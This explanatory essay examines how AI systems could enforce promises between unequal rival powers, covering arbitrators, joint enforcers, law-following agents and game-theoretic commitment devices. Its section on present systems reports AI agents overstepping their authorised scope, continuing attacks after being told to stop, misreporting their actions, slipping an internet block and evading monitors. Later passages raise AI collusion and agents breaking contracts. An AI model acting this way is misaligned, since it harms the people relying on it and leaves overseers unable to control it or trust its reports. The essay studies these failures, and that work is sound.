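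She suggests three ways such a system could come about. AI laboratories or safety organisations could build it in advance, AI systems already in use could build it together, or an agent that several others happen to trust could offer the service in return for resources or security.

The arbitrator has no weapons, so the promise depends only on the intention of the party that made it. If the stronger party in the ten-year example really would pay the 250 units, it could prevent the war just by proving that it would. A party that would stop paying could not get a certificate, so it has a reason to change before the examination, perhaps by handing the payments to an AI agent trained to value keeping promises. Once the arbitrator has certified that agent, the handover works as a commitment device.

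A certificate describes a party on the day of the examination, and a government can lose an election or replace its agent the day after. Leskelä raises a related problem: an agent that redesigns itself to be easy to read might first change something outside itself, such as by ordering a second agent to take the payments back. The arbitrator could then truthfully report that the first agent intended to pay, and the weaker party would still lose the money.

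A party that no longer needs to be trusted can stop submitting to the arbitrator without disabling it. In year one, the stronger party does need trust and has good reason to submit, because war is worth 500 to it and a settlement could be worth up to 700. The weaker party can rely on the result to the extent that whatever the arbitrator examined will still be in charge in year two.

The arbitrator can handle almost any kind of promise and does not require the parties to understand each other's designs. The main objection is its cost. In the ten-year example, avoiding war saves the two sides 200 units in total, so an arbitrator that cost them more would not be worth having, though many pairs of parties could share one. Leskelä thinks the expense might be temporary, because relations between the parties may have settled once they have made most of the valuable promises. This is less reassuring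 for a weaker party that will need new promises whenever conditions change.

Relying on existing trust is an alternative that might take fewer resources in some cases, and a weaker party could even profit from it. Suppose two rivals could gain 90 units from a deal, but each trusts only a small third party. Under the Myerson value, a game theory formula for dividing gains that rewards parties for connecting others, the go-between receives 30 units, as much as each rival, although it contributes nothing else. The rivals may not agree to use this formula, but the go-between still has some leverage because both trust it and it can refuse to help.

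### A joint enforcer with its own weapons

A joint enforcer is an AI-run body that rival parties build together and equip with enough force to make each of them keep the terms of a deal. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that great powers might build one, and credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one while it still can.

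The argument begins with Fearon's and Powell's explanations of why rivals fail to reach settlements they would both prefer to war. On this account, rival great powers mainly lack an enforcer. States have occasionally solved the problem by creating one, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of military force. But rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted with enough force to bind them all.

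One premise of the essay is that an AI in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The rivals' AI systems would work out the details. They could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights, or hold the weights in joint custody.

The last premise is that leaders would trust the result. Few presidents today would give an AI system control of their missiles, but by the time leaders face this choice, AI systems may be running much of the army and the economy, and the deal would be recommended by systems the leader already relies on. The leader wouldn't need to trust them completely, only to think the deal was better than a pre-emptive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months.

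If this is right, each side gives up its forces in return for the best terms it can get. According to the essay, small agreements would probably grow into larger ones, because each party would rather settle the balance of power than leave it open to challenge.

The essay considers several ways that this could fail. Leaders might forbid their AI systems to bargain, but the leaders could still bargain themselves unless the country had somehow bound itself against making deals. The parties might have incompatible goals, but they could hold a lottery for the prize, and an enforcer could make the loser accept the result, which Powell's raffle had no way to do. A lottery would not help if one side valued the other's losses for their own sake, because the damage done by war would be part of what it wanted. The essay regards this case as contrived.

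It gives more weight to the limits of inspection and adds that every tool for checking an AI system needs checking too. The reply is that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

The ten-year example supports this reply. Suppose the weaker party gets the first year's 100 units and would get another 300 if the enforcer works. Waiting is then worth 100 plus 300 times the chance that the enforcer works. Fighting at once is worth 300, so the weaker party should wait if it thinks the enforcer has at least a two-in-three chance of working, which is well short of certainty.

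The same calculation also shows the problem with relying on an enforcer that doesn't exist yet. The two-in-three chance has to account for the risk that the enforcer is late as well as the risk that it is faulty. If the balance of power shifts in year two, an enforcer that is ready in year three doesn't help the weaker party. The stronger party would also have a reason to delay the work, because it would no longer need a deal after the shift. The weaker party can foresee this and may decide to fight before the enforcer is finished.

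A reader commenting on the essay similarly objects that, as the stakes rise, each side's fear of losing may become intolerable and lead to war before anyone has built an enforcer. The reader asks whether AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk that somebody takes everything. The essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that it also puts more pressure on everyone to negotiate. It also accepts that one party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others, while the rest are still working out how to build the enforcer. The argument depends heavily on whether the enforcer or such an advantage would come first, and the essay gives no estimate of this.

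Unlike the other devices, a joint enforcer could, once built, hold the stronger party to its promise even after the weaker party had lost all power to punish a breach. To do this, the enforcer would have to stay more powerful than the stronger party, even if that party kept growing. A party could also try to disable the enforcer by hiding weapons from it or by controlling the factories and power stations it runs on.

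Nothing in the design makes the terms fair. According to the essay, the settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and have the enforcer protect the arrangement indefinitely.

### Merging the rivals' AI systems

AI systems might also form reliable alliances by combining their goals, a possibility Leskelä mentions, citing Wei Dai. This would be similar to a merger of two companies, which can no longer break their agreement with each other because they have become one company. A joint enforcer, by contrast, leaves the parties separate, and they might still want to cheat.

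This is easiest to picture for an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If the stronger party's agent has the function U_S and the weaker party's has U_W, the merged agent could choose whatever outcome maximises

wU_S + (1 − w)U_W,

where w is the weight the parties agree to put on the stronger party's goal. The weaker party's weight doesn't fall as its army shrinks, so the merged agent has no reason to abandon it after year two.

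Each side's share depends on how its score rises with what it receives, as well as on the weight w. Suppose the merged agent has 900 units to divide and w is 0.6. If each side's score rises by one point per unit, the agent gets 0.6 points for each unit it gives the stronger party and 0.4 for each unit it gives the weaker one, so it gives all 900 to the stronger party. If the scores rise with the square root of what each side receives, the division is about 623 to 277. If they rise with the logarithm, so that doubling a side's holdings always adds the same number of points, the division is 540 to 360.

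A weaker party would therefore be unwise to accept a weight of 0.4 before working out what the merged agent would do. Each side could also gain by misrepresenting its goal before the merger. The parties could avoid some of these problems by writing the shares, or the odds of a lottery, directly into the new agent's goal.

Merging also requires a clear statement of each agent's goal, which current AI systems don't have. Leskelä groups merging with the early proposals about reading source code. In one of these, developed by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can cooperate safely, because the other side can't change its program without losing the cooperation. Leskelä thinks advanced systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to understand, partly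 because other agents would then trust them more. In that case, AI systems would be bad at making commitments at first and improve over time.

For today's AI systems, the nearest equivalent would be to train a new agent together and retire the old ones. But software is easy to copy, so the stronger party could keep a hidden backup of its old agent and restart it once the weaker party had given up its own. Even without a backup, the governments behind the agents would still exist, and they would keep their armies unless the merged agent controlled those too. A complete merger protects a weaker party well, but if the stronger party has kept something back, the weaker party may be worse off than before because it no longer has its own agent to detect this.

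### Loyalty to an owner and loyalty to the law

These devices would take time to build, and until then ordinary AI agents may make promises harder to believe. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, argues in *Law-Following AI 3* that this is likely if agents are loyal to their owners but indifferent to the law. States and companies act only through agents, so if one side cannot show that its agents will carry out an agreement, the other has little reason to sign it.

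His example has two companies, X and Y, leading the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They consider sharing the eventual profits so that neither has to compromise on safety. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to enrich Y's shareholders. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X couldn't claim a share even if X found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts, so that X couldn't enforce a good legal claim at any reasonable cost. X foresees this and turns down the deal.

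O'Keefe proposes that both companies agree that every sufficiently advanced agent they train, use or benefit from will follow the law. A neutral third party, bound to confidentiality, could inspect the agents. The companies would tell the agents that the agreement binds them, and would have all their other agents give it full effect. The companies would read any ambiguous term in the way that restricts the agents more. In a dispute, neither side could use an AI system unless the other had free and equal access to it. This last term would matter a lot to a weaker party, which might otherwise lose a good case because the other side had a far better AI lawyer.

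O'Keefe says the agreement would probably not be watertight. It also relies on a law that binds both companies and that neither can change. A government that controls its own legislature can repeal the law that obliges it to share, and its law-following agents would then follow the new law. A weaker state therefore has reason to prefer agents that follow a treaty, since the stronger state can't rewrite a treaty alone. O'Keefe mentions Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia later violated.

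His argument is a problem for the claim in *Freeing Thucydides* that leaders would accept a deal because they already trusted their own AI systems. If an agent puts its leader's interests first, the leader has good reason to trust it, but a rival has good reason not to and would have to let it help build the enforcer. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that a loyal agent may break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judges that the breach would help its government. The other side can't easily tell whether the government intended the breach and may assume it did, so even a government that meant to comply would find its good faith hard to prove.

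The two arguments are compatible if governments make their agents follow some shared law or treaty before they start negotiating over the enforcer. That would require a smaller agreement first, while the agents were not yet trustworthy.

### How well present systems stay within limits

No government has yet built a treaty-following agent, but AI companies already set limits on what their agents may do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In tests it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

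The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is complete. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it inside its permitted scope. A treaty is an obstacle to some of what a government wants done. Competing governments will want persistent agents, and may be less willing than OpenAI was to hold one back.

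The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has a mixed record of staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI rated it above GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure. But the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that in simulated cybersecurity exercises GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests it kept attacking after the testers told it that anything not on a list was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

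The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, though a government that owned the model could also switch those off. The model may also have realised that the targets were not real. Nobody had trained it specifically to follow a treaty, and a serious effort to do so might produce much better results. But its excuses are the kind that a government's lawyers might offer for a breach, and a treaty-following agent is meant to refuse to act on them.

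An agent that guards a treaty would also have to be reliable across a very large number of actions. If a government's agents take ten million actions a day and one in a million breaches the treaty, there will be ten breaches a day, and the other side will not know which were deliberate. Recorded cases of unauthorised activity by agents already extend well beyond a few tests. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

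Response times matter too, especially for an armed enforcer. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how an OpenAI research model got around the block on its internet access on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and stopping the training run took roughly two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, with internet access cut off.

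The Straits Times also reported that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review is close to the neutral inspection that O'Keefe proposed, though a treaty partner would presumably want the inspectors to return to check the fixes.

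OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's own safety findings, quoted in Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An agent that does this would be a poor choice to run a treaty's payments, because the weaker party might not learn that deliveries had stalled until it was too late to respond.

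## Which agreements become possible, fair and unfair

If an AI system could hold both sides to anything they signed, it would protect a promise of 300 units in the ten-year example just as well as a promise of 500, and either would prevent the war. Enforcement determines which deals the parties can keep, but not which of those deals they choose, and that choice makes a difference of 200 units to the weaker party.

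Game theorists have closely studied which outcomes two parties could sustain if their promises were perfectly reliable and each promise could depend on the other side's. These outcomes include generous agreements and very harsh ones.

### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

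The result can change if the players submit programs that read each other, as Tennenholtz proposed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the name CliqueBot for his program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. A player who switches to any other program makes the other player's CliqueBot defect, and can get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

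*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other. This would be a serious problem for rivals that build their AI systems separately. If the weaker party could get cooperation only by copying the stronger party's program exactly, it would also have to accept the terms written into it.

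Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its move. When two of them meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. The chain ends because every program in it has a chance ε of cooperating without running another. If ε is 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average, and all the earlier programs copy the last one's cooperative move. FairBot cooperates with a program that always defects only 5% of the time, so that program earns 1.1 on average instead of the 2 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

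Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove the other side will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that these programs and Oesterheld's cooperate with each other, so the two sides don't have to agree on a method beforehand. Oesterheld's program works less well with more than two players, because it can't simulate more than one opponent without the risk that the simulations never end (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Several weaker parties dealing with one strong one would need a different design.

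### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional promises can support outcomes other than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that for any two-player game with a finite number of moves, there is a set of commitment devices that can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its security level. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. Tennenholtz had already proved a version for programs, which Kalai and colleagues extended to outcomes that depend on a shared lottery.

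In the proof, each player's device specifies a joint plan and a fallback. If both devices specify the same plan, they carry it out. Otherwise, each uses its fallback, which holds the other player to its security level. A player who rejects the plan therefore gets no more than its security level, so it has no reason to reject any plan that gives it at least that much.

When the plan includes a lottery, each device also submits a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and use the part after the decimal point to decide the result. If either side picks its number at random, the other can't bias the draw, so two parties that distrust each other don't need a referee to run it.

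The theorem assumes that both players know the game and each other's payoffs, and that nobody can tamper with a device once its owner has chosen it. Each device must also respond to the other device itself, not to the move that device produces. Kalai and colleagues show why with two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The problem disappears if each advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might run. The proof is for two players, though Kalai and colleagues say the technique extends to more if the players who punish a deviation can coordinate. The paper leaves open whether such devices would be practical.

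Every player may also decline to use a device and play the game as it stands, but this gives the weaker party little protection. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Each spouse is free not to hire a lawyer, but the other side's lawyer can punish that choice.

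### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two parties can divide 100 units if they agree. Without a deal, the stronger party gets 70, the weaker party gets 5, and the remaining 25 (the surplus) are wasted. Any division of the 100 that leaves neither side worse off than without a deal gives the weaker party between 5 and 30.

| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 5 |
| The stronger party takes the whole surplus | 95 | 5 |
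| The parties split the surplus equally | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| The weaker party takes the whole surplus | 70 | 30 |
| The worst the theorem allows for the weaker party | 100 | 0 |

The last row is possible because a party's security level can be lower than its no-deal payoff. Suppose the weaker party's 5 units come from hill farms. The stronger party could burn them, but normally wouldn't because it would lose more than it gained. The weaker party then expects 5 without a deal but can guarantee itself only 0. If it cannot push the stronger party below 70, the theorem covers every division that gives the weaker party between 0 and 30.

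To sustain a division of 98 to 2, for example, the stronger party could set up a device that burns the farms unless the weaker party accepts. Without the device, the weaker party could ignore this threat, since carrying it out would hurt both sides. If nobody can switch the device off, the weaker party does better to accept 2, because refusing would leave it with nothing. It would have had 5 in a world without commitment devices. Declining to commit doesn't help the weaker party, because the stronger party can set the device to count silence as a refusal.

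The theorem supports a division of 70 to 30 as well as one that gives the stronger party 98, along with many wasteful outcomes, and it doesn't determine which of them the parties will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that the two could usually settle on a contract by talking. Between very unequal parties, that talk is a negotiation in which each side wants a different contract.

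Even a rule that sounds fair, such as an equal split of the gains, gives different results depending on the baseline. The weaker party gets 17.5 if the parties measure gains from their no-deal payoffs, but 15 if they measure from their security levels, which leaves 30 units to split. A stronger party with all the bargaining power would keep the whole surplus, as Acemoglu's ruler did once he had an enforceable contract.

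Kalai and colleagues suggest that devices supporting only some outcomes, such as efficient or "fair" ones, may be desirable. For instance, an enforcer could refuse to uphold any terms that left a party below its no-deal payoff. In the example, this would rule out anything under 5 for the weaker party but still allow anything from 5 to 30. Someone would have to establish the no-deal payoffs, and the stronger party would have to accept this enforcer even though it might be able to build its own. The weaker party therefore has a large stake in who designs the enforcer, even before anyone discusses terms.

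### Revealing private information on conditions

The theorem's assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs is often false. Suppose the weaker party's no-deal payoff is either 5 or 20, and only the weaker party knows which. The stronger party still expects 70 without a deal and can make one final offer. An offer of 20 always succeeds and leaves the stronger party with 80. An offer of 5 leaves it with 95 if the weaker party's no-deal payoff is 5, but if that payoff is 20, the weaker party refuses and the stronger party gets 70. The low offer is better for the stronger party whenever it puts the chance that the payoff is 5 above 40%. Some negotiations then fail even though a deal would have saved 10 units, and an enforcer can't help because the parties have signed nothing.

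Conditional promises alone don't remove this difficulty. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), when players have private information, such promises can sustain only outcomes that are also incentive compatible, meaning nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know.

DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add a device that can disclose private information conditionally. In this example, the weaker party's device could prove that its alternative is worth 20, but only to a device already committed to offering at least 20 in response. They prove a folk theorem for this setting, which requires no mediator, and give conditions under which the result is efficient ex post, meaning that even someone who knew all the private information could not find an outcome that every party preferred.

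The conditions protect a party that would like to prove something but fears how the other side will use the proof, as Japan did in 1904. They do less for a party whose secret is that it is desperate. If every weaker party with a good alternative can prove it, one that stays silent in effect admits that its alternative is poor. A stronger party that thought a poor alternative was unlikely would have offered 20 to everyone. Once disclosure is possible, it can offer 5 to anyone who doesn't disclose. Fewer negotiations break down, but the weakest parties lose the 15 units they used to gain from the other side's uncertainty.

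### Binding payments that fail to bring cooperation

Parties might also bind themselves to pay for good behaviour. In an example from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one player can either take 1 unit for itself or take nothing and let the other player have 10. It would normally take the 1. But if the other player makes a binding promise to pay 5 for the second choice, each ends up with 5. Any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off, so here too the parties have to settle on one of many possible deals.

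When both sides can make binding promises, the outcome is not always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) found this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, which studies games where players can first commit to pay one another depending on the moves they make.

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If players A and B each promise to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating, cooperating becomes the best choice for both. The payments then cancel out, and each gets 3.

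But A can do better by changing its promise. It now offers B 1.1 for cooperating if A defects, and 6 for cooperating if A cooperates too. B will cooperate in either case. The offer of 6 looks generous, but it commits A to defecting, because having to pay it would make cooperating far too expensive. A ends up with 3.9 and B with 1.1, and their combined payoff falls by one unit.

Tewolde and colleagues report that Jackson and Wilkie's result rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each side can make such offers alone. Later researchers have therefore studied contracts that take effect only if the other side accepts. In the example, B would reject A's new offer. If B then defected, A would still cooperate to earn B's 2.1, and B would finish with 2.9. Foreseeing this, A would keep its original promise. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that having the players take turns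 making offers is also more efficient, in a certain sense, than having them do so at the same time.

The offers in Jackson and Wilkie's model are perfectly enforceable, so better enforcement would not solve this problem. The right to refuse the other side's commitments does help B. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contract designs rule out wasteful outcomes but share the gains unequally, so efficiency does not guarantee fairness either.

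### Experiments with AI agents

Until recently, researchers had to write the programs for these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

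They then had agents running on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other in ten runs each of the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. In each run the agents wrote ten programs, and before each rewrite they could study the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive their opponents when it was advantageous did not substantially outscore those opponents, and agents told to avoid deception lost only moderately to the others. In a simulation where successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but purely self-interested agents displaced both in the coin game. The two players always started from equal positions, so the experiments did not directly test deals between weak and strong parties.

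These programs could see each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that had only partial information about each other, and found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more transparency supported more cooperation. But they worry that AI systems meant to check one another might collude against the people who rely on them; a deal can be fair to the parties that sign it and still harm outsiders.

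Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas to compare contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. Each agent proposed a contract that attached payments to particular moves, the agents voted on the proposals, and each could then accept or reject the winning contract. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and 0.80 with contracts.

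All six models did better on average with contracts than without any mechanism, but some gained much more than others. A version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. One game gave the two players different roles, but no game gave them different payoffs if cooperation failed. The gap between the models therefore came from how they played rather than from a stronger starting position. Two parties with equal armies could face a similar gap if one had a better AI negotiator.

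Those contracts were self-enforcing once the agents accepted them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents had to carry out plain-language contracts themselves, and they broke them when it was convenient. They also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule-based program that made concessions. Telling the agents not to break contracts helped, but often substantially reduced their earnings.

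One study, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), did test unequal parties. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a small board of coloured squares. One player held red chips and the other blue, and each step used up a chip of the matching colour. A player who reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. On 40 of the 80 boards, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player could not, so the blue player would score zero without a deal. The players could promise to supply chips for each other's steps, but they broke about a third of these promises. In some versions of the game, they could first negotiate a contract that software would enforce.

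On the unequal boards, contracts that listed which squares each player would pay for raised the weaker player's average score by 68%. The stronger player's score did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to see how to exploit the stronger position. In 49% of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares. The weaker player may have benefited partly because its opponent bargained badly, and more capable models might drive a harder bargain.

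The stronger player's advantage was easier to see when the contracts transferred points instead. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was to receive points from the other. This may be fair, since the stronger player had to give up chips to help and could reasonably ask for compensation. But the stronger player gained most by making take-it-or-leave-it offers, which brought it a net 7.4 points on average. Both players beat their no-deal scores on only 10% of the unequal boards with point-transfer contracts, compared with 6% with contracts that listed squares and none without a contract.

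Transparency also helped the stronger player. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, it stood to gain a net 12.9 points from its contracts when each side could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. This fits the worry about disclosure, because a stronger party that can see how badly the other side needs a deal can demand better terms.

On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts. The model that interpreted the plain-language contracts made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, but players relied on the contracts too heavily and stopped making the extra trades they still needed. States negotiating a treaty in ordinary language could make the same mistake.

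Wyse and colleagues used six fairly small or older models, played most boards only once per model, and always let the red player open the negotiation. Red secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where it had no advantage, so speaking first probably explains part of what it gained on boards where it had one. The weaker player's no-deal score was also zero, the lowest possible, so the experiment could not show whether a stronger party would use a commitment device to leave a weaker one worse off than with no deal.

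## Reasons for the strong to offer generous terms

In the chip-trading experiment, the stronger player often shared more than it had to, perhaps because the model playing it bargained badly. A government with good advisers would want a reason to do the same. It might fear that it will eventually lose, find that it gives up almost nothing by sharing, want to stop paying for guards, or want to keep rules that protect both it and the weak. Anyone who expects AI enforcement to produce inclusive deals has to assume that the strong party has at least one of these motives.

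### Insurance against losing

While two rivals don't know which of them will come out ahead, each has a reason to insure against losing by agreeing to share the gains. Fin Moorhouse gives an example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. In his example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Before they know who will win, they can agree to divide the 10,000 between them.

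Moorhouse assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Value is then the base-10 logarithm of resources, which makes winning worth 4 and losing worth 0. If the stronger party wins with probability p, the contest is worth 4p to it, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. The weaker party would accept a guaranteed 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is then:

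S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each side would accept as little as a sure 100 units, even though it would get about 5,000 on average from the contest. The two minimums total 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Fighting has no cost here, so the whole surplus comes from the two sides' dislike of risk, whereas in Fearon's examples it came from the cost of fighting.

When one side is far ahead, the surplus to share is much smaller. If the stronger party has a 99% chance of winning, it wants at least 9,120 units, and the weaker one would settle for 1.1. That leaves a surplus of 879, so the weaker party could get anywhere from about 0.01% to 8.8% of the total. Both sides would accept an equal split only if neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

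Waiting also tends to shrink the surplus. Suppose the stronger party has an 80% chance today, and next year's news will move that to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 today. Next year it will be 6,016 at 90% or 9,353 at 70%, which averages 7,685. The fall is bigger than the rise because S(p) drops faster as the odds become more lopsided. The expected surplus shrinks whatever the odds are today, provided that today's estimate equals the average of next year's possible estimates. It should, because if the two sides expected the odds to drift one way, they would already have adjusted their estimate.

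The stronger party may still want to wait. If the two always split the surplus equally, it gets 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting it gets either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. The weaker party gets 4,211 by signing today and values waiting as much as a guaranteed 3,759. The weaker party could therefore offer the stronger one an extra 400 units to sign now, and both would be better off than if they waited. Moorhouse concludes that with such side payments, both parties should prefer an early deal.

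The argument depends on how the stronger party feels about risk. Suppose instead that value is linear for both sides, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. At even odds, each side then demands 5,000.5 units. At any odds, the two demands total 10,001, one more than the deal has to divide, because the loser of a contest would have kept its single unit. There is no longer any gain from insurance, but a deal might still save the cost of a fight. If the contest destroyed a tenth of the prize, the demands would total 9,001 and leave 999 to share, much as in Fearon's account.

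The table shows the range of deals at different odds. In the last column, only the stronger party's values have changed, and the weaker party still dislikes risk.

| Stronger party's chance of winning | Least the weaker party would accept | Most the stronger party would give | Most it would give if its value were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 8,415 | 2,000 |
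| 90% | 2.5 | 6,019 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 880 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 92 | 10 |

It isn't obvious which kind of stronger party to expect. A government that wants its citizens to be safe and comfortable will run out of uses for extra resources fairly soon, but one that wants to spread its religion to as many minds as possible won't. *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) suggests that linear values, like the second government's, may become more common as people grow enormously rich, because they will already have satisfied their easier wants. If so, the motive for insurance may be strongest before people become that rich.

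A weaker party that fears losing will accept worse terms. At odds of 99% to 1%, a weaker party with linear values would hold out for 101 units, but one with logarithmic values would take 1.1. Another of Moorhouse's examples shows the same effect between two equals. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds, and only Bob dislikes risk. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in a boom and receive 8 otherwise. He prefers this arrangement, even though on average he gives Annie 11 units more than he receives.

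Insurance also excludes parties with almost no chance of winning. With Moorhouse's numbers, a party with a one-in-a-million chance could get at most a tenth of a unit from the stronger side, which is less than the one unit it would keep after losing. No deal is possible at those odds, although Moorhouse says that some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty. Most countries are not close to gaining a decisive strategic advantage in AI, so a great power has little reason to buy insurance from them.

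### Generosity that costs almost nothing

A stronger party that has no fear of losing might still share if it can give the weaker party what it wants while giving up little. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future society in which most people want roughly what people want now, and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also prefer different places or materials, or differ in how patient they are. Sometimes the same resources could serve both groups. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could together create beings that have plenty of both.

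They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that parties who don't trust each other could still trade. They also expect AI negotiators to find bargains that people overlook. But they expect little trade between groups that have linear values and want very specific things. For example, two people devoted to different gods could trade less with each other than either could with someone who mostly cares about the environment.

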